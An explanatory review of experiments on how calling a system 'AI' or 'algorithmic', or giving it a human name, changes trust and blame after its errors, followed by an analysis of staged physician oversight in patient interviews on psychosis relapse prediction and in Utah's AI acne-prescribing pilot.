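### One bad forecast in twelve

Candrian and Scherer ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants made 12 forecasts with a system's help and saw the correct answer after each. The system was almost perfect in every round except the sixth, when it was wrong by roughly 20 percent. After every round, participants rated their confidence in the system's forecast from 0 to 100 percent.

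| Study | People analysed | What they forecast | Trust in "AI" after the error | Trust in "algorithmic" system after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | Students' grades | 67.14 | 57.11 |
| 2 | 657 | Share or cryptocurrency prices | 67.07 | 62.65 |
| 3 | 561 | Share prices | 64.68 | 60.17 |

In all three studies, participants trusted the system more after an error when it was called "AI", by about 10 points in Study 1 and about 4.5 in Studies 2 and 3. Candrian and Scherer don't report adjusting for earlier trust in Study 1, so some of that gap may have existed before the error. They did adjust for it in Studies 2 and 3, and the difference remained.

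Trust in the "AI" also recovered faster. In Study 1, it rose by about 2.4 points a round after the error, compared with 1.6 for the "algorithmic" system.

At the end of Study 1, participants rated how likely a similar error was to happen again, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those whose system was described as "algorithmic" gave ratings 1.14 points higher, so the description changed stability attributions. It did not reliably change how much control people thought the system had over the cause of the error.

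The evidence that stability attributions explain the loss of trust is weaker. Candrian and Scherer tested whether these attributions explained differences in satisfaction, not trust. Each extra point of stability went with 0.109 points less satisfaction, also measured on a 7-point scale, so the estimated effect of the description through stability was 1.14 × 0.109, or about an eighth of a point. Participants answered both questions after the last round, so their satisfaction could have influenced whether they thought the error would recur. Neither of the later studies measured stability.

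### Harder tasks and explanations

In Study 2, half of the participants forecast share prices and half forecast cryptocurrency prices. The researchers told everyone that cryptocurrency prices are much less stable. After the error, people forecasting share prices trusted the "AI" 7 points more than the "algorithmic" system (66.49 against 59.44). Among people forecasting cryptocurrency prices, the gap was about 2 points (67.66 against 65.47), which could easily be due to chance.

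Candrian and Scherer conclude that a difficult task removes the disadvantage of the "algorithmic" system, because people blame the task. The effect of the description differed by about 5 points between the two markets, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference works out at roughly −1 to 11, so the description may have mattered just as much for cryptocurrencies. The satisfaction ratings support the conclusion a little better, because the difference between the markets was statistically significant for them (p = 0.044).

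Study 1 also gives a reason to doubt the proposed mechanism. Each extra point of perceived difficulty was associated with 0.233 points less controllability, and each extra point of controllability with 0.122 points more stability. Moving from the bottom to the top of the 7-point difficulty scale would therefore lower stability by only 0.17 points through controllability (6 × 0.233 × 0.122), while the description changed it by 1.14 points. If difficulty does cancel the effect of the description, it probably does so in some other way.

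Study 3 used only shares, and half the participants got a short explanation of the error. The explanation did not affect trust immediately afterwards, but it did affect how quickly trust in the "algorithmic" system recovered.

| Description | Explanation | Points of trust regained per round |
|---|---|---|
| AI | No | 1.24 |
| AI | Yes | 1.30 |
| Algorithmic | No | 0.90 |
| Algorithmic | Yes | 1.73 |

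Without an explanation, people were slightly more satisfied with the "AI" (5.92 against 5.70 out of 7). With an explanation, satisfaction with the two systems was almost the same. The explanation may have suggested that the cause of the error was temporary, which people had perhaps already assumed about a system that learns. This fits the theory, though the researchers didn't ask participants in Study 3 whether they expected another error.

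All of these results concern trust, not reliance. Participants in the price studies could revise their own forecasts after seeing the system's, but Candrian and Scherer report only how confident and satisfied people said they were.

### The description changed along with the name

The researchers changed both the term for each system and its description, although the paper's title refers only to terminology. They described the "AI" as self-learning and the "algorithmic" system as following rules. Participants in Study 1 noticed the difference, rating the "AI" 6.49 and the "algorithmic" system 3.03 on a 7-point scale from repetition and low learning skills to adaptation and high learning skills.

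The experiments compared how people react to a failing system when researchers describe it as an AI that learns and when they describe it as an algorithm that doesn't. They can't show that the name "AI" alone would have had any effect. Candrian and Scherer acknowledge this, and explain that without a description some participants might not have known what "algorithmic" meant.

Researchers could separate the effects of the name and the description by telling each of four groups about one system: an AI that learns, an AI that follows fixed rules, an algorithm that learns, or an algorithm that follows fixed rules. If the description matters more than the name, people should forgive the learning algorithm's errors more readily than the rule-following AI's.

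Names alone can have some effect. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) examines how terminology changes people's view of a system, and Candrian and Scherer report that of ten common terms, "artificial intelligence" made a system seem the most complex. But people don't always prefer the more modern-sounding name. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot."

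If a company's program follows fixed rules, calling it "AI" without saying that it learns might not soften people's reactions to its errors. Saying that it learns might soften them, but would be false. Candrian and Scherer recommend that such companies explain the error and point out that the task is hard.

People aren't necessarily better off if they keep trusting a system after it makes an error. Both groups saw the same forecasts, so the two systems were equally reliable, but average trust was 67 in one and 57 in the other. At most one of those figures can match the systems' reliability, and the experiments don't show which was closer.

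### When a company's algorithm causes harm

In a paper published in 2021, before ChatGPT, Srinivasan and Abi asked participants what they thought of companies responsible for failures that had harmed or offended people. Overall, participants were more forgiving when an algorithm had made the mistake than when an employee had.

In one test with real money, participants read that an electronics company had used the phrase "Chinese virus" in a campaign to raise money to fight Covid-19. They could then donate some of their $1.50 payment through the company. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. Even in the algorithm group, people strongly agreed that a human at the company had caused the error (5.81 out of 7, against 6.29 in the other group). They seem to have understood that somebody had chosen to use the algorithm.

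Two other experiments compared an ordinary algorithm with one that sounded more human or more capable of learning. In the first, an investment company's customers had lost money because of a financial manager, a "financial algorithm program," or the same program named Charles. In the second, Twitter had shown some users offensive tweets because of employees, algorithms or machine-learning algorithms. Participants rated the company on five scales, such as bad to good, and higher averages mean a better opinion.

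| Failure | Ordinary algorithm | Altered algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses (372 people) | 4.25 | 3.74 (named Charles) | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets (310 people) | 4.76 | 4.21 (machine learning) | 4.20 |

In both cases, the altered algorithm lost nearly all the advantage the ordinary one had over a human. The name Charles also lowered donations. Participants had a chance of winning $5 and said how much of it they would give to a hunger charity through the investment company. They offered $2.05 on average after the unnamed program's error, $1.60 after Charles's and $1.57 after the manager's.

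The Charles experiment tests the effect of a name more cleanly than anything in Candrian and Scherer's paper, because the program was otherwise the same. The Twitter experiment changed the description along with the term, as Candrian and Scherer did. Participants in the machine-learning group also read that such algorithms learn from past data and analyses to make their decisions.

### Whether blame explains the difference

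Srinivasan and Abi argue that people blame an algorithm more if they think it has a mind, and in particular if they think it has agency, the capacity to intend and to act. In their account, an algorithm seems to have more agency if it uses machine learning or has a human name, so people hold it more responsible for the harm its errors cause and then think worse of the company.

In an experiment with 251 people about a fault in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control, participants attributed more agency to employees than to an algorithm (4.87 against 3.65 out of 7) and more responsibility for the harm (5.11 against 4.53). People who saw more agency also assigned more responsibility, and those who assigned more responsibility thought worse of Fiat Chrysler.

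But agency was also associated with a better opinion of the company, independently of responsibility. Each extra point of agency went with 0.39 points more responsibility, and each point of responsibility went with an opinion 0.28 points worse, so a point of agency lowered opinion by about 0.11 points through responsibility. Apart from responsibility, it went with an opinion 0.31 points better. The net effect is 0.20 points in the company's favour, so perceived agency can't be the main reason people judged the company more harshly after a human error.

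Srinivasan and Abi report no measure of agency or responsibility in the Charles and Twitter experiments, so their explanation for those results is an inference. They did ask participants how much they thought a human had caused the error. Charles scored 4.26 on this question and the unnamed program 4.15, and the machine-learning algorithm didn't score reliably higher than the ordinary one. People can see a program as human-like without thinking a human caused its error, so a question about the program's own agency would have been more useful.

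Reactions also depended on the kind of task. In another experiment, a university had wrongly rejected hundreds of Asian-American applicants. People viewed the university more favorably when an algorithm rather than employees had made a mistake about test scores (4.46 against 3.99), but less favorably when the algorithm's mistake was about personality and likability (3.76 against 4.28 for employees). They may have felt that the university shouldn't have let an algorithm judge personality at all.

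The kind of supervision a company promised after a fault could also affect what people thought of it. When an algorithm had caused the fault, people thought better of Fiat Chrysler if it promised more technological supervision (4.71) than if it promised more supervision by managers (4.13). When employees had caused it, opinions leaned the other way (4.15 for technology and 4.63 for managers). Perhaps people want a remedy that fits the cause of the fault. The experiment measured opinions of the company, not whether people wanted somebody to check the algorithm.

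### Why "learning" could help the tool and hurt the company

The two sets of results are compatible because people can trust a tool without approving of the company behind it. Suppose a bank's self-learning program wrongly freezes a customer's account. Because the program is still learning, the customer might expect it to do better next time but also blame the bank more for letting an unfinished program handle people's money.

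Participants' situations also differed. Candrian and Scherer's participants kept using the system, so they had a reason to care whether it would improve. They saw five excellent forecasts before the bad one and more afterwards. In the Charles and Twitter experiments, participants only read a short account of a failure, with no record of good performance to weigh against it. Nobody asked them to use the algorithm again, so any improvement would probably have mattered less to them.

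The errors differed in seriousness. A poor forecast of an anonymous student's grades at worst costs the participant a small bonus, while the company failures involved lost savings, dangerous cars and offensive messages. People may be willing to let a system learn from a harmless mistake but not from one that hurts somebody. This is plausible, but neither paper compared mild and severe errors while keeping everything else the same.

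The comparison groups weren't equivalent either. Candrian and Scherer compared a learning system with one described as rule-based. The Twitter experiment used "algorithms" as the comparison, and participants were free to assume that these learned or that they didn't. Participants might also have thought that a machine-learning algorithm had learned to show offensive tweets and would keep showing them. In that case, "learning" would have made the cause seem more stable, the reverse of what Candrian and Scherer found. Srinivasan and Abi didn't ask whether people expected the problem to continue.

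One experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would tell half the participants that a tool learns and the other half that it follows fixed rules. Participants would use the tool for several rounds and then see it make either a harmless or a serious error. They would then say whether they expect the error to recur, who is to blame, whether they will follow the tool's next piece of advice and what they think of the company. If describing the tool as learning raised both trust in it and blame of the company after the same error, the two papers' findings would be compatible.

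### Human-like wording when nothing has gone wrong

Critics of anthropomorphic language, including some who advise teachers on classroom wording, worry that it makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people and 16 invented products, such as a language tutor and an app that checks skin problems. They wrote two descriptions of each product, one with human-like wording and one without. Participants saw eight pairs of similar products, one in each pair described in human-like terms, and chose the product in each pair that they would trust more.

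The human-like wording presented the product in one of four ways: as something that thinks, acts independently, has biological parts such as neurons, or communicates. The researchers ran the experiment twice and changed which products got which kind of wording. Some participants chose the product they would trust for themselves, some chose the one they thought would give most users better results, and some made both choices.

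The table shows how often people choosing for themselves picked the product with the human-like description. If wording made no difference, the figure would be about 50 percent.

| Type of product | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| Personal assistants | 55.8% | 55.7% |
| Drones | 43.0% | 49.5% |
| All eight types | 50.8% | 51.3% |

Across both studies, people chose the human-like description 51.0 percent of the time, which isn't reliably different from half. There were almost 5,000 choices, so an average effect of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely. The results for judgements about other users were much the same.

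Some products were exceptions. People preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both studies, although the wording was about thinking in the first and acting independently in the second. They preferred drones described in less human-like terms only in Study 1. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Inie and colleagues made many comparisons. They conclude that the combination of product and kind of wording matters more than human-like wording in general.

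In their comments, participants often gave reasons unrelated to wording. Some chose whichever product would do less damage if it failed. One trusted AI more with transporting goods than with transporting people. Participants had to pick a product even if they distrusted both, so the results show which description they preferred but not how much they trusted either product.

Removing human-like words can protect people from the false beliefs those words encourage, but the technical wording also misled a few participants. The researchers replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" in the description of an email assistant called Cameron. One participant said they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI," apparently without realising that it was one. Another preferred a legal product because it "doesn't use neural networks," although the researchers had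 only renamed them "weighted networks."

Reading longer texts also had little effect. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans between January and May 2026, when chatbots were already familiar. Each person read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do," while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them."

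Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by how responsible each was for various harms. In one example, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. Participants also answered questions about losing control of AI, safety testing, and AI's effects on jobs and on society overall.

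The wording had no substantial effect on any of these views. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, and found evidence that the effect was absent or small, rather than merely failing to find a difference. The method could detect a change in opinion, because a separate group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI. However, Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure to human-like language could have effects that one reading session doesn't.

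Their result is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that human-like language shifts blame onto machines, but it doesn't refute the Charles experiment. In that experiment, the name belonged to the program that had just lost people's money. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of general articles and then asked about other systems. People may pay more attention to a program's description when that program has caused the harm they are judging.

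### Which mental qualities go with trust

"Human-like" covers several qualities, which may affect trust in different ways. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental capacities. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and ten experience, such as fear, guilt and pleasure. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

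The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. When the two choices differed, participants switched 58 percent of the time. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as participants were before seeing it. Switching left their accuracy almost unchanged.

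In a geography quiz, people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more. Those who thought it was more able to have experiences, such as feeling guilt, followed it slightly less. This makes sense because a good memory is more useful than feelings for answering geography questions.

Participants also rated whether ChatGPT is conscious. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but didn't follow it more in the quiz. They may have followed it slightly less (a correlation of −0.10), but the evidence for this was weak. From a questionnaire alone, researchers might have concluded that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people rely on it more.

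In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar division among 270 American Reddit users who saw an AI assistant built into the site. People who thought the assistant was more intelligent rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. Once the researchers accounted for perceived intelligence, seeing the assistant as human-like was reliably associated only with higher benevolence ratings. So people may think a human-like assistant means well without thinking it is any better at its job.

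Both findings are correlations. People who have had good answers from ChatGPT may have come to see it as intelligent and to follow its advice, without either causing the other. Colombatto and colleagues didn't vary how they described ChatGPT, and learning wasn't one of the 20 capacities. Still, their results suggest why calling a system self-learning, which sounds like a claim about ability, might affect trust differently from giving it a human name.

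### How large the effects are

The experiments on errors used different scales. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, makes the results roughly comparable. Researchers usually call a result of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| What people heard about the system | What the researchers measured | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-learning "AI," not a rule-based algorithm (Study 1) | Trust in the system | 0.46 higher |
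| The same (Study 2) | Trust in the system | 0.22 higher |
| The same (Study 3) | Trust in the system | 0.22 higher |
| Machine-learning algorithm, not just an algorithm | Opinion of Twitter | 0.36 lower |
| Program named Charles, not an unnamed program | Opinion of the investment company | 0.28 lower |

A difference of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person whose system was called "AI" would report more trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. Wording shifts the average reaction to an error, but it doesn't explain most of the variation between people.

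Only one research team has found the advantage for "AI", though it has done so three times. Each time, the label came with a description of learning, and the system made a single error among otherwise excellent forecasts. None of the newer papers repeats that test. The penalty for "machine learning" comes from one experiment with about 100 people in each group. The penalty for a human name also comes from one experiment, with slightly larger groups.

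## Staged human oversight of medical AI

A medical system's mistake can harm a patient, so it matters who checks the system and when they can stop. Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026) interviewed 58 potential patients in the UK about this for *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*. All had psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, for example by hearing voices.

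The algorithm would use a phone to collect answers to questions about symptoms, along with sensor data about movement and sleep, and would warn patients or clinicians of a likely relapse. It was still being developed, so participants described how they would feel about a system they had never used. The researchers recruited a deliberately varied group from six areas between November 2022 and November 2023. They interviewed each person once, usually for about 43 minutes, and sorted the answers into themes. The interviewers explained machine learning step by step, using YouTube and Netflix as examples, which may have encouraged participants to expect the algorithm to improve.

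### Early errors and repeated false alarms

Participants often called early mistakes inevitable or understandable. One said "it took YouTube years to get its algorithm right," and another expected "some sort of trial period." But they expected the algorithm to become more accurate, and said that repeated errors would destroy trust. One compared an algorithm with too many false alarms to the boy who cried wolf, because patients and clinicians would start ignoring it. Another had already stopped paying attention to a wearable device that kept detecting stress wrongly.

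A few participants, however, would trust the algorithm only if it never made a mistake, and a minority thought such a system could never be accurate enough.

Even a fairly good algorithm could raise many false alarms, because most patients don't relapse in any given month. Suppose that 3 out of 100 patients will relapse this month, and that the algorithm gives a warning for 80 percent of them and for 10 percent of the other 97. On average it will give 2.4 correct warnings and 9.7 false ones, so about four in five warnings will be false. If developers halve the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, about two thirds of the warnings will still be false, so patients who expect the algorithm to improve steadily may not notice that it has improved.

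Participants worried about missed relapses too, because the lack of an alert could give people "a false sense of security." Several thought a false alarm was less serious because they could tell their clinician that they were fine. But one of them pointed out that people who are relapsing don't always know it.

### Who should check the warnings

Most participants wanted a warning to lead to a phone call or conversation, and generally assumed their own clinician would check it. A clinician who knows a patient can tell that sleeping until one in the afternoon is just a lie-in. But one participant doubted that mental health teams would know how to interpret the data, and several suggested a dedicated team to confirm or reject warnings. Some also wanted patients, friends or relatives to be able to report mistakes. One thought an outside organisation should oversee the system if a private company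 ran it.

Human oversight didn't reassure everyone, because some participants were more afraid of the clinicians than of the algorithm. People who had been through forced treatment worried that a warning would lead to more medication or another stay in hospital. One said the data could give clinicians "ammunition." Participants who trusted their clinical team were less worried about occasional errors.

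Two participants saw human checking as part of how a machine would learn. One expected a self-learning system to use its mistakes to correct itself, but was comfortable with this only "as long as you have a team that are evaluating it." The other thought the team's decisions would help the program "work out things better as it goes along."

Two remarks aren't enough to settle the question, and Eisner and colleagues didn't measure how strongly participants believed that the algorithm would learn or how much checking they wanted. In a direct test, researchers would tell half the participants that a relapse algorithm stays fixed and the other half that developers regularly retrain it on clinicians' corrections. All participants would say what share of its warnings a person should check today and in a year.

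### An AI that prescribes acne treatment in Utah

A pilot in Utah applies the idea of a trial period. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering adults in the state a first prescription for acne without a doctor's appointment. Patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can only choose from a set list of treatments that go on the skin, and the pilot doesn't cover severe acne or oral medicines.

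Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of them:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
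| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | None given |

Other reports differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600. ABC News quotes the company directly, so its version is probably the most reliable.

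To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that pilots leave close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule," so a company that misses a target stays at its current stage. The office also acknowledges that the Utah Medical Board has raised concerns about how it supervises the prescribing pilots.

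Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla, relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and specifies that this is not an endorsement of the product. It also forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

The same office has since proposed a stricter definition of checking. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law from 24 November under which "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a clinician too many outputs to judge properly wouldn't count. Only Nolla's first stage meets this definition. The draft would still allow the later stages, but only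 under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Nolla already has.

### How much 100 cases can show

If the AI treats 100 patients without a serious error, its true error rate might still be well above zero. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance of no serious errors in 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
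|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Almost 0 |

A system with a 3 percent error rate would get through 100 cases without an error only about 5 percent of the time, and a worse system would do so even less often. So 100 error-free cases are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so for 500 error-free cases it is about 0.6 percent.

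These limits assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 100 cases in which they found no serious errors are compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 6 percent.

Nolla's target of zero serious adverse events is also easier to meet than a target of zero errors, because the wrong acne cream rarely puts anyone in hospital. Suppose the AI chooses the wrong treatment for 10 percent of patients, and one wrong treatment in 100 causes a serious event. Then 0.1 percent of patients have a serious event, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of completing the first stage without one. Acne is a good place to start because mistakes do little harm, but for the same reason, the absence of serious events reveals little about how often the AI is wrong.

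The 95 percent agreement target is more informative. The company reports that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate is exactly 96 percent and each of the first 100 patients counts once, the AI will still miss the target by chance about one time in five. An AI with a true rate of 93 percent will meet it about 29 percent of the time. The second stage has several times as many patients, so it should distinguish these two rates much better.

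However, physician agreement is an imperfect measure of whether an AI is right. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with 91 percent of its renewal decisions, rising to 97 percent after a second physician's review. In some of the original disagreements, the first physician may therefore have been wrong, or either decision may have been reasonable.

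Physicians may also agree with an AI because disagreeing is risky. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed. When the story included no AI, 56.3 percent sided against the radiologist, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. A physician who expects this reaction has a reason to go along with the AI when in doubt, which would raise the agreement rate without making the AI more accurate. However, only 48.8 percent sided against the radiologist when told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

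### The comparison with a junior doctor

Nolla's stages resemble the supervision of a junior doctor, whose seniors might approve every decision at first, then review them afterwards, and eventually look at only a few. Commentators on the Doctronic pilot have also compared the requirements for AI and doctors. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that the authority to prescribe has until now required "years of education, supervised training, standardized testing, and formal licensure." Experts interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) weren't against AI prescribing, but thought an AI should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

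The people running the pilot instead describe the stages as a test. The state says its main reason for such agreements is to gather evidence about whether its rules should change. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had already tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases and that the first 100 patients were "just a chance to do it live."

Unlike a junior doctor, a fixed model doesn't learn from being checked. Suppose each makes 5 serious errors in the first 100 cases, and a senior physician corrects them all. If the junior doctor learns enough to halve that error rate, the next 400 cases will include about 10 serious errors. The fixed model will make about 20, however carefully the physician explained what was wrong. The physician's corrections helped the model's first 100 patients, but they will help the next 400 only if somebody uses them, for example to retrain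 the model or to decide which kinds of case to send to a human.

Nolla could retrain its AI on the physicians' corrections between stages, which would make it more like a trainee. But patients who hear that doctors checked the first 100 prescriptions might assume the AI has learned from those doctors, when the checks may only have measured how often it was wrong.

One advantage of a model that doesn't learn is that its record stays relevant to a supervisor. A junior doctor improves, so their first 100 cases soon become a poor guide to their current ability, whereas a fixed model's first 100 cases remain as good a guide to its performance next year, provided that its patients stay much the same.

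A fixed model can also repeat one mistake on a much larger scale. If it mistakes another skin condition for acne, it may do so for every patient with that condition, whereas ten junior doctors would probably not all make the same error. If 2 percent of patients have the condition, there is a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 has it, in which case the first stage can't reveal the problem. The chance is higher if people with the condition are slower to sign up for a new app.

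### When the patients or the model change

The state has already dealt with part of this problem by changing one of its rules. Doctronic's AI could originally move to its second phase after handling 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, and each group advances separately.

A run of 250 error-free prescriptions is compatible with an overall rate of serious errors of up to about 1.2 percent. If the prescriptions are spread evenly over five groups, each group has only 50, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 5.8 percent in that group. An AI could therefore be excellent at renewing blood pressure tablets but poor at renewing antidepressants, without this being visible in the total.

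The same applies to patients. Nolla's pilot is for adults, but Fadul told KSL that he hopes to offer the service to people aged 13 and over if the data support it. Data from adults alone can't support that, because teenagers may differ in their skin, their health problems and how they answer a questionnaire. Good results in adults are a reason to try the AI on teenagers, with a physician again approving every prescription at first.

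Updating the AI also weakens the evidence, because the record comes from the old version. If Nolla retrains its AI after 500 error-free cases, the new version will probably behave much the same, but it could fail on cases the old version handled correctly.

The company can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on the 500 old cases. If the two versions recommend the same treatment for 490 of them, physicians need to look closely at only the other 10. This check works only if the company kept those cases out of the retraining, and it doesn't cover kinds of patient who weren't among the 500.

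Without such a test, a bad update could go unnoticed for a while in the third stage. Suppose Nolla is issuing 1,000 prescriptions a month when an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1 percent. About 10 patients a month will get a seriously wrong prescription, but in 37 percent of months, the 10 percent sample of about 100 prescriptions will include none of these errors. A physician also reviews every case with a side effect, but that won't help a patient whose only problem is that the treatment doesn't work.

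Under the agreement with Utah, the company must follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and any amendment needs written approval from all parties. So whether retraining the model counts as an amendment depends on how closely the proposal describes the model. The state's draft law would address model changes more directly by requiring hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they use.

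Normally, a company that makes a significant change to an approved medical device has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since a change in the law in 2022, the company can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, the results the new version must achieve, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover still needs a new application.

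For example, a company might get permission to retrain a skin-image tool on new photographs every six months, provided that each version does at least as well as the last on a separate set of test images. The FDA would then approve the procedure for changing the model as well as its current version. Such a plan suits developers who release occasional updates, but it can also cover updates that the software makes automatically.

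It isn't clear whether Nolla's AI needs any of this. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before launch. Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones, and the state's AI office accepts that its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority.

The value of a plan for future changes also depends on the test it requires. If a new version must complete 100 test cases without a serious error, a version that makes serious errors in 1 percent of cases has a 37 percent chance of passing. A company that retrains every six months gets two attempts a year. With 500 test cases, the chance of passing on each attempt would be less than 1 percent.
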